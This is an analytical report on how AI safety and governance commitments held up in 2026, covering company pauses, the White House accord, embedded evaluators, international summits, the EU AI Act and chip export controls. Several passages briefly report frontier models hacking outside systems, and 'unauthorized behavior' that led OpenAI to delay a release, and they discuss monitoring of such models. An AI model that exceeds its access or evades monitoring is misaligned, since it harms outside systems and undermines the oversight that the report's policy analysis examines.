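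OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, after a halt of at most eleven days, but did not tell the public until 23 October. During those 22 days, a rival deciding whether to slow down in response could have been counting on a pause that had already ended. Unlike the parties in the repeated-game model, competitors could not see what OpenAI was doing and had to rely on its announcements.

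Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI now bars frontier models from the internet during training. No written policy had required either the general halt or the ban. The August containment rules had failed in practice, but OpenAI replaced them with something stricter instead of dropping or ignoring them. For as long as the ban lasts, the duty has deepened rather than fractured.

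The ban is also the kind of simple rule Kydland and Prescott favored. An inspector can check whether a training cluster has an internet connection far more easily than whether a risk is "sufficiently minimized".

The sequence of a break-in, a partial repair, another lapse and a stronger repair looks like failing forward inside one company. But OpenAI didn't have to bargain with anybody over the repair, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly several companies or governments would act. The repair was also still incomplete. On 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

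On 28 September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was much better at completing tasks, but the company's researchers had raised concerns about unauthorized behavior. This time the framework's rule on releases clearly applied, and OpenAI followed it. Doing so was also a fairly big sacrifice, since the company didn't release a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, until mid-November, about seven weeks later and shortly after Anthropic had released a new model.

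Outsiders can't tell from the length of the seven-week delay why it ended. OpenAI might have fixed the problem, or the pressure to release might have grown until weaker evidence seemed good enough.

### Warnings from inside OpenAI

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report appeared the day after OpenAI acted on its researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1, while Sam Altman, its chief executive, was presenting new products at the company's developer conference. Altman also said that OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

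Under the framework, any employee can raise concerns about possible violations, and OpenAI promises to track and appropriately investigate them. Executives who dismissed warnings about security may have shown poor judgment, but they broke this promise only if the warnings concerned a violation of the framework and nobody investigated. The reported dismissals are serious evidence about how the company weighed safety in a calm period, but they don't establish that it broke the promise.

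On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

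Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people who annoy it. Without the investigation's findings, there is no sound basis for saying whether OpenAI kept its promise to protect people who raise concerns.

The effect on other employees matters whatever the reason for the firings. The three wrote that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. A company's own researchers are often the only people who can see that a test was too easy or that an alarm went unanswered. If they become more careful about what they tell outside evaluators, the company can more easily break any duty that depends on its own judgment without being noticed.

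### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The text is one page long, excluding signatures.

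It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" at companies that train and deploy frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them as follows:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
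2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they identify.

The wording about hacking is a response to the summer's disclosures, which by then included a fourth case from Anthropic. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

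The accord has no legal force. Trump described it as morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, the measures might one day become "laws or regulations", but the signatories accept them either way.

Unlike the companies' Seoul pledge of 2024, the accord calls for an outside auditor, whose reports go to the company's own board. But it lacks the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, because none of its four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. The layers determine who checks the controls, while each company decides how strong the controls should be.

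Outside auditing might still have helped in July. An auditor who asked OpenAI for a list of tool-using runs without monitoring would have found the weakness OpenAI later described. METR and Redwood's findings in October also suggest that outsiders with access find things a company's staff have missed, even just after a major security review.

The accord fits the pattern that the failing-forward thesis predicts. It left the largest gap open, because no public authority can compel a company to do anything. On paper, it strengthened the duty of companies that had no outside auditor or independent board committee. It changed less for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had some board-level oversight.

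It is unclear whether the accord will lead to further commitments. Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. A weak agreement can reduce the pressure for a stronger one, as the European Central Bank's bond purchases did. No Chinese developer signed, so even perfect compliance would not cover the competitors that American companies most often cite as a reason not to slow down.

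### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Anthropic had committed to the idea of embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within a company with access close to an employee's, before the accord. In its October post *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff this access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The company cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

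OpenAI followed a month later with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for deciding scope, resolving disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessors work on site within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

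No earlier safety policy had required either company to host embedded evaluators, and this is probably the most valuable change to come out of the crisis. Several of the duties discussed so far depend on facts that only the company could otherwise see, such as how close a model is to a threshold or whether a paused training run has really stopped. Embedded evaluators make the companies' existing duties harder to break in secret, so by the test used here, those duties have deepened.

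Unlike METR's staff, bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change and punish it if it refuses. METR's staff can write a critical report, but they cannot stop a training run or a release. Like the European Commission in 2003, they have to leave the decision to others, in this case the company they are examining.

Redactions and delays are reasonable because a report on weak security could help an attacker, but a company could misuse them in a crisis. A 60-day delay would do little harm if the report covered last year's practices, but it could last the whole time a company was deciding whether to release a dangerous model. The agreed scope has a similar weakness, because an evaluator allowed to study monitoring may have no right to examine a decision to restart training.

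OpenAI's quick imitation fits Amodei's idea of a race to the top. But OpenAI was also under scrutiny for its incidents and for firing researchers who had dealt with METR, and it had signed an accord that called for outside evaluation. Any of these might have been enough to prompt the imitation.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, and the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make later models more powerful.

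Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In his essay, he gave a more general reason, that AI had reached its "most treacherous stretch" and developers needed to slow down enough to get through it safely. Without a known trigger, outsiders can't tell when the company would have to pause again.

No written commitment was clearly triggered, so none can be counted as having held. The duty to pause that Anthropic dropped in February remains fractured, because a voluntary pause of fixed length doesn't restore an obligation to stop whenever safeguards are late. Amodei hopes to formalize the new steps over time. Writing them into Anthropic's policy would count as deepening, but until then the company can end the experiment without breaking a promise.

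The delay may also gain very little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that favors a much longer slowdown. The model's median estimate was that six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

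The figure is so small because research continues during the delay. When the run starts, the company can use what its researchers have learned by then, which makes up for most of the lost time. The estimate is the same as if research had continued at about 93–95% of its normal speed for six weeks.

The 14-day wait looks less impressive but could do more. AI models now speed up the work of building their successors, so each wait delays that speedup. Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every 60 days, and each one makes its research 20% faster. Holding each model back for 14 days would set the company back about 2.3 days per model, or two weeks over six models. Lifland's far more detailed calculation gives a similar answer. If Anthropic kept up the wait as progress accelerated, the delay to full automation of AI research would be a median of about two weeks, and the delay to automation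 of nearly all white-collar work would be about four.

These forecasts are very uncertain. They also estimate when dangerous capabilities will arrive, and postponing those capabilities was not quite Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay. If its computers are more secure when training starts in January, the model will be harder to steal, even if it arrives almost on schedule. The six-week delay should therefore be judged partly by what Anthropic's security and alignment teams accomplish, and METR's embedded staff are well placed to report on that.

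If the estimate is right and the pause set Anthropic's technical progress back by only a few days, a less sincere company might have accepted it too, particularly one preparing to sell shares and hoping to reassure investors and governments. The delay is therefore much weaker evidence of Anthropic's resolve than six weeks of complete inactivity would have been, though it is still some evidence because the commercial cost of a later release could be larger.

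Amodei recommends a legally enforced waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's own wait is two weeks. The difference follows its February policy, which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks everyone should do. Waiting two weeks does Anthropic little harm while it is at or near the front. The real test will come when a rival releases a stronger model and Anthropic has already built a competing one but has thirteen days left to wait.

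## International AI agreements under rivalry and alarm

A developer that waits before using a new model falls behind only if its rivals don't wait too, so an agreement between governments could make promises to wait much easier to keep. Governments began looking for one in November 2023, when Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Three more summits followed. The EU passed a binding law and then postponed part of it, and in September 2026 the United States and China promised to set up a way of warning each other about AI incidents.

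### What countries and companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the EU. They recognized that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again in 2024. The declaration set no other deadline and created no way to check what the signatories did.

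On the second day a smaller group, which did not include China, endorsed a plan for governments to test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that most leading developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, though the institute later tested models from several of them.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more exact. Each of the sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in those assessments. A company could therefore keep the last promise by saying that no outsiders took part. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, again without China, agreed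 to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk by the same date.

Ten of the sixteen companies published something by the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. About half of these publications appeared in the last ten days, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu AI missed the deadline. All six had signed, though some could argue that they weren't building frontier models. Missing the date had no formal consequence.

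xAI's document was a draft. The company promised a revised version within three months and took about six. And publishing a framework is easier than writing one that says when to stop. Almost none of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored did so, although the Seoul text had asked for thresholds and for explicit steps if a model crossed them.

The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments. In August 2025, Time reported that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking this promise, because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published safety information only weeks later. Google said it was honoring its commitments. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a new model, so the text alone could not settle the dispute.

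### Different agendas at Paris and New Delhi

| Summit | Main promise | Deadline | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Study the risks of frontier AI together | Meet again in 2024 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, Britain and China |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Paris summit | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, 2025 | Make AI inclusive, sustainable, safe and widely available | None | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain |
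| New Delhi, 2026 | Spread AI's benefits and cooperate voluntarily | None | More than 80 countries, including the US, Britain and China |

The Paris statement contained no risk thresholds, so the ministers missed their own deadline. Companies made new voluntary commitments at New Delhi, but these concerned sharing data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages. Nobody repealed the Seoul promises, but participants at later summits stopped asking about them. The international scientific report on AI risks that came out of Bletchley did last, and had reached its second full edition by February 2026.

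Competition is one possible explanation for the change. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model three weeks before the Paris summit, and it performed close to the best American models at a much lower price. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

But the dates don't fit very well. The Seoul ministers were already calling the French meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, before the American election and eight months before DeepSeek released R1. France wanted a summit about investment and public uses of AI, and India wanted one about access for poorer countries. The United States and Britain had also both changed governments between Seoul and Paris. Neither signed the Paris statement, but they gave different reasons, and Britain complained that the text did too little about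 national security and global governance.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 is a better test. Competition was fiercer than a year earlier and the same American administration was in office, yet this time it signed, though its delegation still rejected global governance of AI. The main change was in the text, which required nothing the administration objected to. Downs and colleagues described this pattern in treaties, where many signatures may indicate a shallow promise. Competition probably made American officials more hostile to restraint, but the hosts' priorities and the elections explain more of what happened to the summits.

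### The EU postpones part of its AI Act

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its duties were due to take effect in stages. Companies that break them can be fined, so the act is a useful comparison with the summits. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the European Parliament and the Council of ministers agreed on its terms in May 2026.

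| Duties | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit, policing and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

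The postponed duties require a provider to manage risks, check its data, keep records, allow human oversight and show that a system is accurate and secure before selling it. The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards explaining how to do this were late and many national authorities weren't ready. Without those standards, companies wouldn't have known how to prove they complied. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs for European business.

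Both reasons were probably sincere, but the standards had been late for some time. In July 2025, after dozens of European chief executives asked for a two-year delay, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause or grace period, but four months later the Commission proposed one. As with Anthropic's third version, the practical difficulty was real, and how much weight it got depended on the argument about competitiveness.

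Under the tests used for the other commitments, a delay through lawful amendment is a suspension, and it counts as bending only if the duty returns at full strength. Parliament and the Council made that return more likely by insisting on fixed dates. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend partly on when the standards were ready, with a final limit. With fixed dates, anyone can check in December 2027 whether the duties apply.

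Part of the loss is permanent, though. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, except for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The amendment moved this cut-off along with the start date, so the exemption now also covers systems that reach the market during the extra sixteen months. A company that first sells a hiring system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without ever meeting the rules, while systems that reach the market after the cut-off must still comply.

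The duties that the delay left in place matter more for severe risks from frontier models. Providers of general-purpose models must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also test for and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties affected far fewer companies than the delayed ones, already applied when the Commission proposed the delay, and had a finished code of practice that most leading developers had signed. Withdrawing a duty that companies have already paid to meet is harder to justify than postponing one they haven't, which may be a reason to start with a modest rule early.

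### Two versions of the September deal

China and the United States held one formal round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed under President Biden. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The new dialogue therefore cannot have been a response to the break-ins that AI companies began disclosing that July, although those may have helped put an incident channel on the agenda. Former American officials argued that such talks would also help Washington see China's advances and weaknesses.

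The first exchange was part of the September trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cited a briefing by China's commerce ministry. Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own summary of the results. The American wording below is from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

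| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel" | The same |

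The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", but the term doesn't appear in the Chinese text. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American deadline but not the Chinese one. The larger problem is that neither text makes clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

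Neither government promised to test, restrict or slow anything. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but quoted a Beijing analyst, Wang Zichen, who saw working-level contacts as an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Two days later, China's foreign ministry repeated that it wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, with the American dialogue alongside it (吴 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*).

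### November without a published result

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in New York that the United States and China had a dialogue on AI. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported him as saying that the two countries were still establishing an AI incident channel, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) also described the channel as a plan. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, without committing to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

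Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three accounts of what they agreed on AI differ noticeably:

- Xi called for more communication about safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).
- Trump told NBC that both leaders favored "minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
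- Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

The military understanding would be the most substantial of these. Bessent's version covers far more than the November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But his version is one official's spoken summary, and the Chinese account contains only the general line about human control. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, because a commander who approves hundreds of computer-selected targets in a day is involved in each decision.

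None of these accounts mentions a separate November round of the dialogue, and neither government appears to have published the result of one by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. The promise to talk was one of the easiest either side could have made, so even slight doubt about whether they kept it is discouraging. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

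Even a working channel could be cut off in a crisis, because China has used contacts of this kind to show displeasure. After the speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues and suspended climate talks. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The militaries resumed high-level contacts at the end of 2023, so in the terms used here the arrangement bent, but the two sides lacked it when they most needed it. The AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, and it could plausibly end if the trade truce collapses.

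Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, argue for regular contact before an emergency. This seems right, because an official who warns a rival about an escaped AI agent also admits a security failure and may reveal what the agent can do. Suppose a warning lowers from 5% to 1% the chance that the rival will mistake the incident for an attack. Sending it is worthwhile only if a mistaken retaliation would harm the sender more than 25 times as much as the lost secrecy and embarrassment. In a serious incident it almost certainly would, but officials would have to judge this within hours and with poor information. Agreeing in advance which incidents require a call would leave them much less to judge.

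### Whether one country can slow down alone

Amodei's proposals for American legislation include licensed testing, the compulsory waiting period described earlier, and letting the government block dangerous training or releases. In September he argued that regulating frontier AI would require some cooperation with China, but his November essay focuses mostly on what the United States can do. He rejects a halt partly because, he says, authoritarian states "must not" build advanced AI first.

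Lifland supports most of these measures but doubts that domestic slowing can make the risk very small. That would take many years, he argues, and the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. A little arithmetic supports the general point. Suppose the lead is six months of progress, and the United States slows to a fraction f of its normal speed while China does not slow. China catches up after

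6/(1 − f) months.

If the United States has a six-month lead over a rival moving at normal speed, it loses that lead in a year by slowing to half speed, or in five years by slowing to 90%. Either way, it gives up six months of progress before the lead is gone. Slowing more gently doesn't increase that total, but the United States can choose when to slow down, and might sensibly wait until the models are most dangerous.

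The calculation assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so they might slow down if American developers did, and tighter chip controls might lengthen the lead. Neither is likely to extend a lead of months to the many years Lifland thinks necessary. If safety researchers need only a few well-timed months, Amodei's plan could be enough. The disagreement is mostly about how hard it is to align a superintelligent system, which diplomatic evidence will not settle.

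Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have American developers resume, as slowly as they could without losing. This plan is more conditional than a demand for a permanent halt. Its weakness is that the initial pause would use up part of the American lead before China had promised anything.

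The American government rejects even the milder plan. Trump had called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen he said he opposed strong AI regulations and would not allow them. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Chinese leaders and state-backed media had dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to preserve an American advantage. Each government suspected that talk of slowing down was a trick to benefit the other, though they could not both be right about the same proposal.

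The objection that rivals would gain is strong against slowing AI development alone, but much weaker against offering to slow down only if China verifiably does the same. Making that offer would have few downsides, and a refusal would be informative. The hard questions are whether either side could check the other's compliance and what it would do if it caught the other cheating.

### A treaty that is hard to leave

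*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes an unusually detailed proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to set and check limits on AI training. Members would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, a model from 2023. They would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ and let the technical body monitor them.

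To make this enforceable, every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would move to a declared site open to inspectors, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory. What the chips can do justifies such a low limit. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Sixteen of them would take about 18 days to reach the level at which a run must be declared, and about five years to reach the prohibited level. But someone who hid 100 such clusters and could link them efficiently would reach the prohibited level in about 18 days.

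Better methods would gradually make permitted training runs more dangerous, so the proposal also restricts research that makes training more efficient. This restriction is much harder to verify than the number of chips, because a few researchers with a modest computer may be enough to develop a useful idea. The proposal relies on interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence to detect such research.

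A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, wording familiar from arms control treaties. But during that year it would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them inoperable, so that it couldn't build the prohibited systems after leaving. When Japan left the naval limits, it gave two years' notice and then built warships without restriction. Under terms like these, it would have had to close its largest dockyards first. In the repeated-game model, this requirement removes most of what a party gains by leaving, provided the party complies.

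A state that wants to leave in order to race has little reason to obey. The proposal would counter this, and any serious breach, with protective actions that escalate from measures such as trade restrictions to sabotaging or destroying the offender's AI facilities. The threat might well work against a small country with one large data centre. If the offender were the United States or China, carrying it out would mean one nuclear power attacking another, and each could reasonably doubt that the other would go through with it.

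## Controls on AI chips and computing power under trade and security pressure

Scher and colleagues built their treaty around chips because chips are much easier to count than ideas. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips working together, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that, for these reasons, computing power is easier to detect, measure and withhold than data or algorithms.

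US policy since 2022 provides a lot of evidence on whether a government keeps its own rules on chips once they become expensive.

### Export controls, reporting duties and mutual caps

Export controls deny chips to a rival that never agreed to go without them, so they are not a shared restraint, but they do show how long a government will keep a costly rule while another state pushes back. Reporting duties require developers to tell the authorities about large training runs, which is a small burden. A mutual cap would limit both rivals' computing power and let each check the other's compliance. No two rivals have agreed to such a cap for AI, so the evidence has to come from export controls, reporting duties and older limits on hardware, such as the naval treaties.

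In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Thresholds written into statutes have lasted longer, including the EU's 10²⁵ and the 10²⁶ that California's act uses to define a frontier model. But reporting is a light burden, so its survival is weak evidence of whether a burdensome limit would last.

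Training thresholds also become outdated. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, then after two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, without having to report it. The legislature would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring in smaller developers, who would object.

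### Chips designed to fall just under the limit

The October 2022 export rule covered chips that met two tests. One was a score of at least 4,800 for total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 4,992. The other test was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, essentially an A100 with slower links, which the rule did not cover.

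The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance relative to chip size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored only about 2,370 but had very fast memory that made it good at running finished models. Nvidia complied with the letter of the rule each time, but, as Downs and colleagues would expect, its compliance was little evidence of how much the rule restrained China.

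### Four reversals

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. That month the new administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and allied governments at the time.

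The text nevertheless remained in the regulations for another eighteen months and caused confusion about which older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had to remind exporters that they still needed licences to supply the foreign branches of Chinese companies.

In April 2025, during a tariff war, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. China had begun restricting exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need for magnets. It refines roughly nine tenths of the world's supply. In July the US government promised to grant the H20 licences, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to a deal on rare earths. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

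The affiliates rule, issued on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of, to stop them from buying through subsidiaries. Ten days later China announced much broader controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi agreed on a truce at the end of October, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November, six weeks after it took effect.

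The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to 10 January 2027. China also extended its suspension of controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Both governments can still threaten to restore the controls they suspended.

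The largest concession concerned the H200, a far stronger chip with a TPP of about 15,800. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for exports of the chip to China with case-by-case review. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.

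That ceiling is high. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy 500,000. Running at 40% of peak speed, those chips could together complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six days.

| Rule | Pressure on the government | Who gained from the change | How the government loosened it | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | New administration, protests by industry and allies | Chip sellers and countries facing limits | Announced that it would not enforce it | Fracture |
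| H20 licence requirement | Rare-earth restrictions | Nvidia, Chinese buyers, US manufacturers | Promised licences during trade talks | Fracture |
| Affiliates rule | Broader rare-earth restrictions | Chinese subsidiaries, US manufacturers | Suspended it as part of a truce | Bend or fracture, depending on whether it returns |
| Presumption of denial for the H200 | Lobbying by Nvidia and competition from Chinese chips | Nvidia, Chinese buyers, US Treasury | Changed the standard for licences | Fracture |

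Export controls on AI chips have a built-in escape clause, because the government can always grant a licence. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, an escape clause works only if using it costs the government something. Washington, however, can earn money by granting licences. It sought a 15% share of H20 sales, and a 25% tariff applies to H200s that pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. Such revenue gives the government a reason to relax the controls even in a calm period.

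### Renting chips abroad

Until late 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully avoid some of the controls by renting time on chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of this route on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies operating there.

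Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for significant computing power as a combined TPP of 12 million across all linked sites. That equals about 760 H200s, which would take roughly a year to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. So the rule should stop a Chinese developer from renting enough chips abroad to train a frontier model, while a smaller company could still rent quite a lot. Officials will judge licence applications case by case, so the government can loosen this rule as easily as it loosened the others.

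A scandal prompted the rule. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that, in early November, leaks revealed a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Huang resigned. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The rule's authorship was unusual. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the Commerce Department to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

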